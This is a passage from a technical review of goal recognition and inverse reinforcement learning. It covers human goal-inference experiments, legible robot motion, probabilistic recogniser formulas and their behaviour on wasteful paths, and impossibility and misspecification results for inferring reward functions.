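In the second experiment, people's answers changed along a path, but the fixed-goal and subgoal models could give only one answer for the whole path. The subgoal model did better in the third experiment, where some aliens passed through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points and people expected them to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for this task, treated each detour as a change of goal, which gave no basis for predicting another detour through the same square. People inferred a subgoal more confidently when the detour was longer and when they had seen it more often. Based on this pattern, people would probably infer that the agent who leaves by the east door every morning wants to visit the east door.

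People in these experiments kept assuming that the alien was fairly efficient, and inferred a more complicated goal when its path didn't fit a simple one. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough list of subgoals can reproduce any path exactly, which is why their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The model that uses only the latest step reached 0.96 in the first experiment, against 0.97 for the best model, and a few animations accounted for the difference. In those animations, the alien's latest steps fit goals A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were using the earlier part of the route. In most of the other animations, someone who looked only at the latest step would have given similar answers.

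The instructions also told people that the aliens were intelligent and had goals, and the first two experiments marked every possible goal on the screen. The studies therefore show how people choose among goals once they accept that a goal exists. Outside the laboratory, people may assume a goal too readily, since Csibra and Gergely, in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, describe a strong and early inclination to see behaviour as goal-directed. The wording of instructions may also affect how much efficiency people expect. The second experiment's instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the best β for the changing-goal model fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that this sentence and the harder task may both have contributed to the drop.

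### Predictable and legible movement

An efficient route doesn't always reveal the goal soonest. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement from legible movement in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

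The two can conflict when the goals are close together or lie in similar directions. Take goals A and B from the earlier grid, to the northeast and northwest of the start, but let the agent move freely in straight lines. Suppose an observer judges goals by the plain exponential of the cost difference, with cost equal to distance and β = 1. If the agent moves two units straight towards A, the observer gives A a probability of 0.82. If it moves two units due east, the probability is 0.90. The eastward move adds 1.1 units to the total distance for reaching A, but 3.3 for reaching B. An indirect move can therefore be better evidence for a goal than a direct one, if it is even less efficient for the alternatives.

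Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a score that a robot can maximise. For a path $\xi$ of duration $T$ to the true goal $G^*$,

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0:t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt},$$

where $\xi_{0:t}$ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time $t$, and $f(t)$ is a weight such as $T - t$ that makes early moments count for more. Starting from the most predictable path, the robot makes small changes that raise the score. When it reaches for the right-hand of two objects, the path bends out to the right. Animators use the same kind of exaggeration, but nobody had programmed it into the robot. Legible movement isn't always indirect, though. If there are three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend in either direction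 would suggest one of the others.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable movement on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a human arm or a two-armed robot called HERB reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the movement they expected and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The more legible paths led to faster correct guesses, with an average score of 6.75 for speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for the direct, predictable paths. The direct paths matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB, and both effects were small.

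To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five more people how they thought it would reach for the object. Each described a different movement. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to reach from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. These people may all have expected HERB to be efficient in some sense, but they had different ideas of what was easy for it. Their answers show how hard it is to choose the cost function for a model of human observers, at least when the agent has an unfamiliar body.

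Another problem with the legibility score is that it can keep rising as the path swings wider. In a test with 297 people, exaggeration helped only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. After a very wide swing, they were less confident about the goal than after a moderate one, and more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. A recogniser with a fixed list of goals can't represent that possibility, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the list.

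People also consider new goals when they see direct movement. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which people watched something move straight towards a place they might not have considered as a goal, and supposed that it was one.

### A robot arm with two targets

The Bar-Ilan paper is mainly about an experiment by Inbal Berkovitz and Avi Parush that is harder to reconcile with the standard formulas. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two equally distant targets and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one. They couldn't change their answer. Each person saw the same 14 paths in random order, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

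People tended to answer fastest when the arm took the path farthest from the other target. That path was the straight line for one target but the least efficient path in the set for the other. People were slowest on paths that partly overlapped with a path to the other target, even though they saw only one path at a time and hadn't seen the set beforehand.

A fast answer to a wasteful path doesn't in itself contradict cost-based recognition formulas, although the Bar-Ilan team had expected those formulas to favour optimal paths. As the example with A and B shows, a detour away from the wrong target can be strong evidence for the right one. A better test is whether the formulas predict which paths people find easy or hard.

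To check this, *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* recreated the 14 paths in a simulation and ran several published methods on them. For each path, it compared people's average response time with the moment from which the method's probability for the right target stayed above 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula, Vered and Kaminka's cost ratio and Masters and Sardina's formula gave identical results, as one would expect from the geometry. When two targets are equally far from the start and cost equals distance, all three formulas favour whichever target is currently closer to the hand, regardless of the path the hand took.

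Together, the three formulas accounted for 39% of the variation in human response times ($R^2 = 0.39$), but this came from only one of the targets. They accounted for 9% for the other target, where they converged on the right answer early on every path while people's times varied. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score accounted for 5% overall. The cost ratio failed even though Vered and Kaminka had chosen it for its match with human performance.

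The Bar-Ilan team's explanation is that people first ask which known path the movement resembles and only then where that path leads. Its alternative method, Library-based Rational Goal Recognition (LRGR), starts with a list of known paths to each target. If the observed movement matches a known path exactly, that path scores 1. Otherwise, LRGR constructs a hypothetical path that follows the observed movement, crosses to the nearest point on the known path and then takes the lowest-cost route to the target. The score is the cost of the best route from the start divided by the cost of this hypothetical path. Each target gets the score of its best-matching path, and LRGR scales these scores to add up to 1. If the list is empty, the method reduces to the cost ratio.

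When LRGR had all 14 paths on its list, it accounted for 69% of the variation in people's response times. Any method that matches known paths would probably have done well in this test, as the paper acknowledges, because the list included the path the arm was following. In a harder test, the team removed each path from the list before using it as the observation, and LRGR accounted for 80% of the variation. The correlation with human response times was still significant when the list contained only three randomly chosen paths.

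These results are good evidence that the cost formulas leave out something that people use, but weaker evidence that people use a list of remembered paths. The study used only 14 paths in a single task, and the team hadn't tested LRGR against human responses in any other. The participants had presumably never watched this arm reach for these targets, so it is also unclear how they would have known the paths. The team conjectures that they learned them during the experiment. If so, overlapping paths should have caused little hesitation in the first few trials and more later on, but average response times for each path can't show whether this happened. A general expectation that the arm moves in curves might also produce some of the same hesitation without any memory of particular paths.

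## What does a goal recogniser conclude when the agent wanders?

A recogniser that assumes efficiency should assign less confidence to its answer when the agent acts inefficiently. If an airline passenger has been walking in circles for an hour, she probably isn't taking a short route to any gate, so her position is weak evidence of which gate she wants. Masters and Sardina found that neither of two standard formulas behaves this way. Ramírez and Geffner's sigmoid assigns more confidence to its answer as the agent wastes effort, and Vered and Kaminka's cost ratio increasingly favours the goal farthest from the start.

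### Judging waste without knowing the goal

Whether behaviour is wasteful usually depends on the goal, which the recogniser doesn't know. Masters and Sardina get round this by comparing two records of behaviour, $O$ and $O'$. They call $O'$ strictly less rational than $O$ if

$$c(G,O') > c(G,O) \quad \text{for every candidate goal } G.$$

Whatever the agent wants, it would have done better to behave as in $O$. A cook who heats the oven when no dish on the list needs it is irrational in this sense. So is a cook who gets out a frying pan, peels some potatoes and then opens a can of soup. Each action helps with one dish, but some of the work was unnecessary whichever dish the cook is making.

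Masters and Sardina use a narrower definition, uniformly less rational, for behaviour whose extra cost is the same for every goal. Examples are an agent that walks in a loop back to the same square and one that zigzags while making equal progress towards every goal. These cases are a clean test of a formula because the extra effort gives no reason to prefer one goal to another. The ranking of the goals should stay the same and, if anything, the recogniser should become less confident.

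### Why the sigmoid gains confidence

In the grid example, the agent has gone three steps north and one east, and the sigmoid with β = 1 gives goal A a probability of 0.81. Suppose the agent then takes one step south and one step back north. Both goals lie to the north, so this detour adds 2 to the cost of either plan. The cost difference rises from 0 to 2 for A and from 2 to 4 for the other goal. The likelihood falls from 0.50 to 0.12 for A and from 0.12 to 0.02 for the other goal, but the probability of A rises to 0.87. A second such detour raises it to 0.88.

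The cause is the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator. If $w$ is the wasted cost, the odds on A against B are

$$\frac{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_B+w)}}{1+e^{\beta(\Delta_A+w)}}.$$

With no waste, the odds are 4.2 to 1. The sigmoid is more cautious than the plain exponential here because adding 1 to the exponential term halves A's score, since A's term is also 1, but barely changes B's. As $w$ grows, both exponential terms become so large that the added 1 is negligible. The odds rise to 6.6 after the first detour and approach $e^{\beta(\Delta_B-\Delta_A)}$, or 7.4, which the plain exponential gives from the start. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal always gains in this way when one record of behaviour is uniformly less rational than another.

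One example of the effect uses an 11-by-11 grid with three goals. An agent heads efficiently towards the first goal until it reaches a square marked $v$, then walks in loops that keep returning to $v$. With β = 0.1, the first goal's probability is 0.42 on the first visit to $v$, 0.47 on the second and 0.48 on the tenth. With β = 1, it rises from 0.969 to 0.984.

These increases are small and bounded. With two equally likely goals, one of which fits the behaviour perfectly at first, wasted movement can add at most about 9 percentage points. *Expecting the unexpected* (2021), the journal version of Masters and Sardina's paper, concedes that the anomalies may become noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational. The more serious fault is that the probability doesn't fall. A recogniser using this formula gives at least as much weight to evidence from an agent that has passed the same square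 ten times as to evidence from one that walked straight there.

The zigzag example shows that fault more clearly. The agent again reaches $v$ by an efficient route towards the first goal, but then veers from side to side through four more marked squares, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. With β = 1, the sigmoid gives the third goal a probability of 0.98 at $w$ and the first goal a probability of 0.995 at $y$. Either figure alone would look conclusive. The waste common to all the goals largely cancels out of the comparison, so the result depends on the agent's latest position and hardly at all on how erratically it got there.

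### Why the cost ratio favours distant goals

The cost ratio, $c(G)/c(G,O)$, has a different fault. It measures waste as a share of the journey, so the same amount of waste lowers a nearby goal's score more than a distant one's. Masters and Sardina prove that, for any two goals at different distances from the start, adding enough waste equally to both will give the farther one the higher score.

Suppose the grid also has a goal C, 10 squares west and 10 south of the start. C is 20 steps from the start, but the agent's four original steps all led away from it, so the shortest plan for C that includes them takes 28 steps. After those four steps, A scores 10/10 and C scores 20/28, or 0.71. If the agent then wastes 8 steps, the scores become equal, at 10/18 and 20/36. If it wastes 10, C is ahead, although the agent has made no progress towards it. As the number of wasted steps grows without limit,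 each goal's probability becomes proportional to its distance from the start, so C's probability approaches twice A's.

The same thing happens on Masters and Sardina's grid when the agent loops back to its starting square. It has made no progress towards any goal, so the sigmoid gives each of the three goals a probability of one third. The cost ratio gives the most distant goal 0.36 after one loop and 0.37 after two. At the end of the zigzag, the cost ratio still ranks that goal first, with 0.36, while the sigmoid ranks it last, with 0.02.

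Masters and Sardina note that a method published by Shirin Sohrabi and colleagues in 2016 has the opposite bias. It penalises a goal both for observations that don't belong to the plan and for steps of the plan that the recogniser didn't observe. A wandering path contains about the same number of irrelevant observations for every goal, but the plan for a distant goal has more steps that can go unobserved, so the method tends to penalise distant goals more.

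### A recogniser that adjusts its own confidence

The cost ratio gives misleading probabilities on a wandering path, but its raw scores contain useful information. A goal scores 1 if the behaviour so far fits an optimal plan for it, and less as waste accumulates. Masters and Sardina take the highest score among the candidates as their rationality measure:

$$RM(O) = \max_G \frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}.$$

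Because the measure takes the highest score among the candidate goals, an efficient walk to any one of them has a measure of 1. The measure drops only when the behaviour is wasteful for every goal on the list.

Their self-modulating formula removes the 1 from the sigmoid and uses the rationality measure to set β:

$$P(G \mid O) \propto e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)]}, \qquad \beta = RM(O)^{\gamma}.$$

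The designer chooses the constant γ, which determines how fast confidence falls. In the example, the measure is 1 before the detour, so β is 1 and A has a probability of 0.88. The detour lowers the measure to 10/12. With γ = 2, β falls to 0.69 and the probability of A falls to 0.80. After 14 wasted steps, the probability of A would be 0.59.

For the agent that loops at $v$, the formula gives the leading goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit, 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, barely above the one third expected by chance. The first drop is steep because the loop is long. The β of 0.165 on the second visit implies that one loop is nearly one and a half times as long as the whole direct route to the goal. For the zigzag, the entries below give the top-ranked goal and its probability under each of the three formulas.

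| Square | Sigmoid, β = 1 | Cost ratio | Self-modulating, γ = 2 | β in the self-modulating formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | first goal, 0.97 | first goal, 0.45 | first goal, 0.98 | 1.00 |
| w | third goal, 0.98 | third goal, 0.36 | third goal, 0.63 | 0.23 |
| x | second goal, 0.61 | first goal, 0.37 | second goal, 0.39 | 0.17 |
| y | first goal, 0.995 | first goal, 0.42 | first goal, 0.60 | 0.15 |
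| z | third goal, 0.61 | first goal, 0.36 | third goal, 0.36 | 0.07 |

The self-modulating formula changes its mind as often as the sigmoid, but after $v$ it never claims to be nearly certain.

Masters and Sardina also state a theorem that is too strong. They claim that if one record of behaviour is strictly less rational than another, the formula will give any two goals it can tell apart more similar probabilities. Their argument shows only that β falls, which is enough when the extra cost is the same for every goal. When the extra cost differs, the gap in probability between goals can widen, as it does in the paper's own table. The figures imply that the path became more costly for all three goals between $x$ and $y$, yet the gap between the first and second goals grew from 0.04 to 0.33. The agent had moved much closer to the first goal, and this outweighed a small drop in β. That seems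 a sensible response to the evidence, but it means that confidence doesn't always fall when an agent wastes effort.

### Should confidence fall at all?

A detour that is equally wasteful for A and B shouldn't change their probabilities if the recogniser knows β. The detour is equally unlikely under both goals, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the plain exponential correctly stays at 0.88.

Wandering should lower the recogniser's confidence because β is usually unknown, and wasted steps are evidence that it is low. Suppose the recogniser uses the stepwise Boltzmann model and starts with equal probabilities for a β of 1 and a β of 0.1. After the first four steps, it gives A a probability of 0.82. The step south and the step back make the lower β more probable, and the probability of A falls to 0.76. The self-modulating formula imitates this kind of inference without specifying a prior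 over β.

The result therefore still depends on choices the designer has to make. With γ = 1, the detour would lower A's probability to 0.84, and with γ = 5 it would lower it to 0.69. Masters and Sardina use γ = 2 in their table but don't derive it from any agent's behaviour. The unit of cost still matters. If each step cost 2 instead of 1, the formula would start at 0.98 instead of 0.88.

Dropping the sigmoid also fixes Masters and Sardina's shortcut, which ranks goals using only the agent's start and current position. The same 1 in the denominator had distorted the shortcut's probabilities. With a plain exponential, the shortcut gives A a probability of 0.88 in the grid example, the same as the full calculation. *Expecting the unexpected* therefore strengthens the earlier claim from identical rankings to identical results. However, the rationality measure requires the distance already travelled.

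### Less confident, but no more often right

Masters and Sardina prove that the self-modulating formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the sigmoid. They regard this as a virtue because it keeps the principle that a lower cost difference means a higher probability. The shared ranking also means that the formula's top-ranked goal is wrong whenever the sigmoid's is.

Suppose the agent walks four squares east, then turns round and walks three squares west. It may have changed its mind and decided on B. But it is still one square east of where it started, so A has the lower cost difference, 6 against 8. The sigmoid gives A a probability of 0.88, and the self-modulating formula gives it 0.69. With the self-modulating formula, a recogniser that acts only on probabilities above 0.8 would not act, which could be valuable, but its best guess would still be A. Changing the ranking requires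 different information about the agent, such as the past behaviour on which Elhadad and colleagues train their recogniser.

In other cases, the formula's confidence doesn't drop when it should. The agent that always leaves by the east door on its way to B begins with a step that fits an optimal walk to A, so the rationality measure is 1 and the formula gives A a probability of 0.88. The measure falls only once the behaviour is inefficient for every candidate goal, which here happens when the agent turns back west.

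Masters and Sardina suggest that a recogniser could treat low confidence as a warning that the agent may be trying to mislead it. They cite a 2006 study by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, in which people who drew paths meant to deceive typically produced spirals or zigzags. The measure would detect those paths, but it would miss an agent that took the shortest route to a decoy and turned towards its real goal only at the end, because the agent would look perfectly rational until that turn.

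Confidence can also recover too slowly under the formula after the agent stops wandering. The cost $c(G,O)$ never falls as observations accumulate, so the rationality measure can never rise. If the agent wastes 14 steps near the start and then goes straight to A, the formula gives A a probability of only 0.80 when the agent reaches it. Masters and Sardina leave it to future work to restore confidence in an agent that is "back on track".

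### Tests on larger problems

The loops and the zigzag show how the formulas treat particular paths, but not how often they identify the right goal, and the zigzag has no known destination. Meneguzzi and colleagues ran a much larger test of the 2010 method, the landmark method of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, and their own method based on linear programming. The test covered 8,288 problems in 12 planning domains, including block-stacking, deliveries and the puzzle game Sokoban. Half the problems used optimal plans. The rest used plans from a faster search that allows some waste, and these had about a third more actions on average. In half of each group, the researchers also inserted observations of actions that the agent never took, one for every five real observations or slightly more.

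Each method's score was its agreement ratio, the number of goals in both the method's answer and the reference solution divided by the number in either.

| Method | Optimal plans | Wasteful plans | Optimal plans, spurious observations | Wasteful plans, spurious observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 cost difference | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Landmarks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Linear programming | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

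Waste alone made little difference to any of the methods. This is encouraging for cost-based recognition, but the waste was mild. A planner working towards the true goal still produced the plans, and most of the other candidate goals were random, so nothing biased the wasted steps towards a particular wrong goal. The reference solution also allows for as much waste as the agent's real plan contains.

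Spurious observations harmed the 2010 method far more, because it has to find a plan that includes actions the agent never took. In the Logistics domain, with wasteful plans, its agreement fell from 0.28 when it was given a tenth of the actions to zero when it was given all of them, presumably because the fuller observations also contained more spurious actions. The linear programming method could ignore up to 20% of the observations. Meneguzzi and colleagues had matched that allowance to the error rate they used, but someone using a recogniser in the field might not know the error rate.

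Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, describe a case where wasted movement does change the ranking of goals. An agent starts to loop round towards one of four goals. A person who sees the whole path would consider that goal likely, but the sigmoid, the cost ratio and the start-and-current-position shortcut all rank two other goals above it. The path is wasteful for every goal, but by different amounts. Duhamel and colleagues attribute this ranking to the formulas, which reduce the whole path to two costs per goal and so discard the order of events.

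Their alternative records how much each step changes the remaining cost to each goal, and trains a neural network to weight earlier and later steps. A version that needs less computation uses straight-line distance instead of planned cost. They used video of 489 pedestrians in a shopping street with five possible destinations, training both versions on 391 of the paths and testing them on the other 98. Both were more accurate than the shortcut formula. Part of the networks' advantage may come from training on hundreds of paths from the same street, from which they could learn which destinations were popular.

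That explanation doesn't apply to their second test, which used maps from the video game StarCraft with start points, goals and obstacles that the networks hadn't seen in training. The simulated agents took inefficient routes because they planned with a distance estimate that was sometimes too high. On maps of 16 by 16 squares, the planned-cost version did better than the formula and the straight-line version did worse. On larger maps, the straight-line version came out ahead, while the planned-cost version scaled badly and needed too much computing power to train at 128 by 128.

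Neither study included the self-modulating formula, and their scores couldn't have shown its benefit. Duhamel and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked goal was correct, and the agreement ratio for the 2010 method depends only on which goals have the lowest cost difference. A formula that doesn't change the ranking would get essentially the same score on either measure. Testing whether the self-modulating formula's lower confidence is justified would require checking whether goals it assigns a probability of 0.6 are correct about 60% of the time.

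## How wrong can an inferred objective be when the model of the agent is wrong?

A recogniser that chooses from a list of goals can at worst pick the wrong one, but one that infers a whole reward function can also misestimate how much the agent wants something, or infer that the agent wants what it is trying to avoid.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 two steps later. Its discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the later reward is worth only $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ to it now, and it takes the 1. The recogniser knows the size of the immediate reward but not the size $r$ of the later one, and it assumes an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent's choice then implies $0.81r < 1$, so the recogniser infers that $r$ is less than 1.24. If it then had to choose for the agent between that reward and a different one worth 2, both available immediately, it would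 wrongly choose the one worth 2.

Observing the agent for longer doesn't help. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and faces the same choice repeatedly. It values the immediate reward 0.25 more than the delayed one, so it takes the immediate reward 56% of the time. A recogniser that knows β and measures this frequency exactly will solve $1 - 0.81r = 0.25$ and estimate the delayed reward, $r$, at 0.93. Since this is less than 1, the value of the immediate reward, the recogniser infers that the agent would prefer the reward that is actually smaller even if both were available immediately.

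The recogniser could also try to infer the discount factor γ, but it can't do so from this choice alone, because any combination with $\gamma^2 r = 0.75$ fits equally well. If the agent also chooses between 1 now and $r$ after one step, the recogniser can infer from the choice frequencies that $\gamma r = 1.5$. The two equations together give γ = 0.5 and $r$ = 3. This works only because the recogniser has assumed everything else about how the agent plans.

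### Opposite objectives that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a recogniser could infer without such assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Their recogniser is given the agent's exact policy $\pi$ in every state, which is more information than any real recogniser could have. It has to infer which planner and reward function produced that policy from all the pairs for which $p(R) = \pi$.

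Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner follows π whatever the reward is. These are some of the pairs that fit the agent that takes 1 now:

| Planner | Reward now | Reward two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward with a discount factor of 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximises reward with a discount factor of 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Maximises the reward of the next action only | 1 | 0 |
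| Takes the immediate option whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Minimises reward with a discount factor of 0.5 | −1 | −3 |

The minimiser dislikes both outcomes, especially the later one, and reliably does whatever is worst for it after discounting. Any explanation has a counterpart like this, because the behaviour stays the same if the sign of the reward function is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives.

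Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation doesn't help choose among the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the data. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But two useless kinds of pair take hardly any more code than the policy does. In one, the planner ignores its reward and just follows the policy. In the other, the planner looks one step ahead and gets a reward for whatever action the policy prescribes. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the opposite reward function is about as simple as the right one.

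Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would accept as right is more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to specify each of the agent's biases and how strong it is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of the policy doesn't settle which ones are. If this is correct, a preference for simpler pairs leads the recogniser away from the right one.

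The case for opposite rewards is less decisive, because "about as simple" allows for a small difference in length. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of code, so if the reversed pair took ten more bits, the prior odds would favour the original by about a thousand to one. But the original needn't be the shorter one, since a program that minimises is not longer than one that maximises. Observing the agent never changes the odds, whatever they are, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

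This makes the problem worse than the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, in which several reward functions make the same policy optimal. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes most of that ambiguity, but not necessarily this one. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a recogniser that has to act for an agent whose reward function it can't narrow down. Whatever the recogniser does, there is some reward function under which its regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, is at least half the maximum possible.

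### Replies to the impossibility result

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. One example is that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail. A recogniser with suitable normative assumptions could infer the rest from data. Armstrong and Mindermann propose research to find a minimal set.

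Other researchers have supplied their own assumptions, some before this result and some since. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Owain Evans and colleagues built an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into the model, a bias in which people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity, but they assumed a particular kind of noisy planner. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward function, and ran into serious practical difficulties. These methods don't contradict the impossibility result, because each adds an assumption or a source of data that the result excludes.

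The agent's internal workings are another source of data. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice acts rationally under either.

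If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show what she wanted. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the reader would need to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and the variables in a brain have no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we could learn what a human Alice wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a lot about how people behave.

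### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

In practice, recognisers assume a particular behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the common models are harmless. Their setup treats a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Let $f$ be the model that the recogniser assumes and $g$ the way the agent really acts. If the agent's true reward function is $R^*$, the recogniser sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_h$ that would explain it, so that

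$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every $R_h$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ can produce every policy $g$ produces, and that $f$ would lead to a reward function equivalent to $R^*$ if $f$ were correct.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for calling two reward functions equivalent. Under the weaker standard, they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger, they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available and the choice is among the others. The table lists the departures each model tolerates under each standard when the recogniser has unlimited data.

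| Recogniser's model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; ambiguous even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Under the optimality model, the recogniser uses only the set of actions the agent takes, and infers a reward function that makes exactly those actions optimal. Any departure from the model, whether the agent takes an action that isn't optimal or never takes one that is, gives the inferred reward function different optimal policies from the true one. Even a habitual choice between equally good options has this effect. If a walker always takes the same one of two equally short routes, the recogniser infers that the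 other route is worse for the walker.

A recogniser that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one. As long as that is true, it infers the optimal policies correctly, however odd the agent is in other ways. Suppose an agent takes its best action 50% of the time, its worst 30% and a middling one 20%. The recogniser will rank the worst action above the middling one, and so rank some policies wrongly, but it will still infer the optimal policy. For the agent that leaves by the east door on its way west, the recogniser gets even the optimal policy wrong, because the most frequent action in the agent's first state isn't the best one.

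Maximum causal entropy adapts the maximum-entropy model to environments where actions can have uncertain results. The agent gets a bonus for randomness in its current and future choices, so the action it takes most often may not have the highest expected reward. For example, an agent with a weight of 1 on randomness and no discounting might have to choose between a reward of 1 and no reward followed by a free choice among ten equivalent actions. The free choice adds a bonus of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, so the agent picks that option nearly four times as often as the reward. Skalse and Abate place this model between the other two in robustness.

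### Errors in β, the discount factor and the environment

When a recogniser chooses from a fixed list of goals, β strongly affects how confident it is. An error in β matters much less when the recogniser infers a reward function from an exactly known policy, because the error only scales every reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that if the recogniser gets the discount factor wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies. This result might have depended on the paper's all-or-nothing standard, and they supposed that a discount factor close to the true one would give a similar reward function. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) by replacing the standard with a distance between reward functions, which is 0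 if two reward functions rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward function that doesn't.

They found that even the smallest error in the discount factor rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. In the worst case, the recogniser does about as badly as if it had inferred that the agent has no preference between outcomes.

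Their example is an agent that can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 2, and the detour gives 1 on its first step and 0 on its second. If the detour's rewards change to 901 and −1,000, it is still worth $901 - 900 = 1$ with a discount factor of 0.9, so a recogniser that assumes 0.9 can't tell the two reward functions apart. But with a discount factor of 0.89, the changed detour is worth $901 - 890 = 11$ and is now the better route. The recogniser therefore can't tell which route is better for an agent whose discount factor is really 0.89.

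The example depends on huge rewards that almost cancel out. When the choice is between 1 now and an unknown reward two steps later, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 would change the estimate by only about 2%, because there is only one unknown reward and nothing offsets it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the recogniser would then need to be sure that the true reward function is among the candidates.

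A mistaken view of how actions affect the environment has similar consequences. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right has an equal chance of going right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these movements, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move right, and if the rewards for moving left are the exact negatives of these, the agent's behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent only moves straight, so going right earns more under the first reward function and going left earns more under the second. If the recogniser is wrong about whether the grid is slippery, it may conclude that the agent wants to go left when the agent wants to go right.

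### Slightly different behaviour, opposite objectives

Skalse and Abate also show that small differences between the agent's policy and the one the model predicts lead to small errors in the inferred reward function only if the model always assigns clearly different policies to clearly different reward functions. No continuous model does this, and the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

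An agent with very weak preferences acts almost at random, whatever those preferences are. With β = 1, an agent that values one action at 0.01 and another at 0 takes the first 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, it would take the first 49.75% of the time. After watching 40,000 of these choices, a recogniser would still get the direction of the preference wrong about one time in six. If the agent also had even a tiny habit that the model left out, more data would not correct the resulting error.

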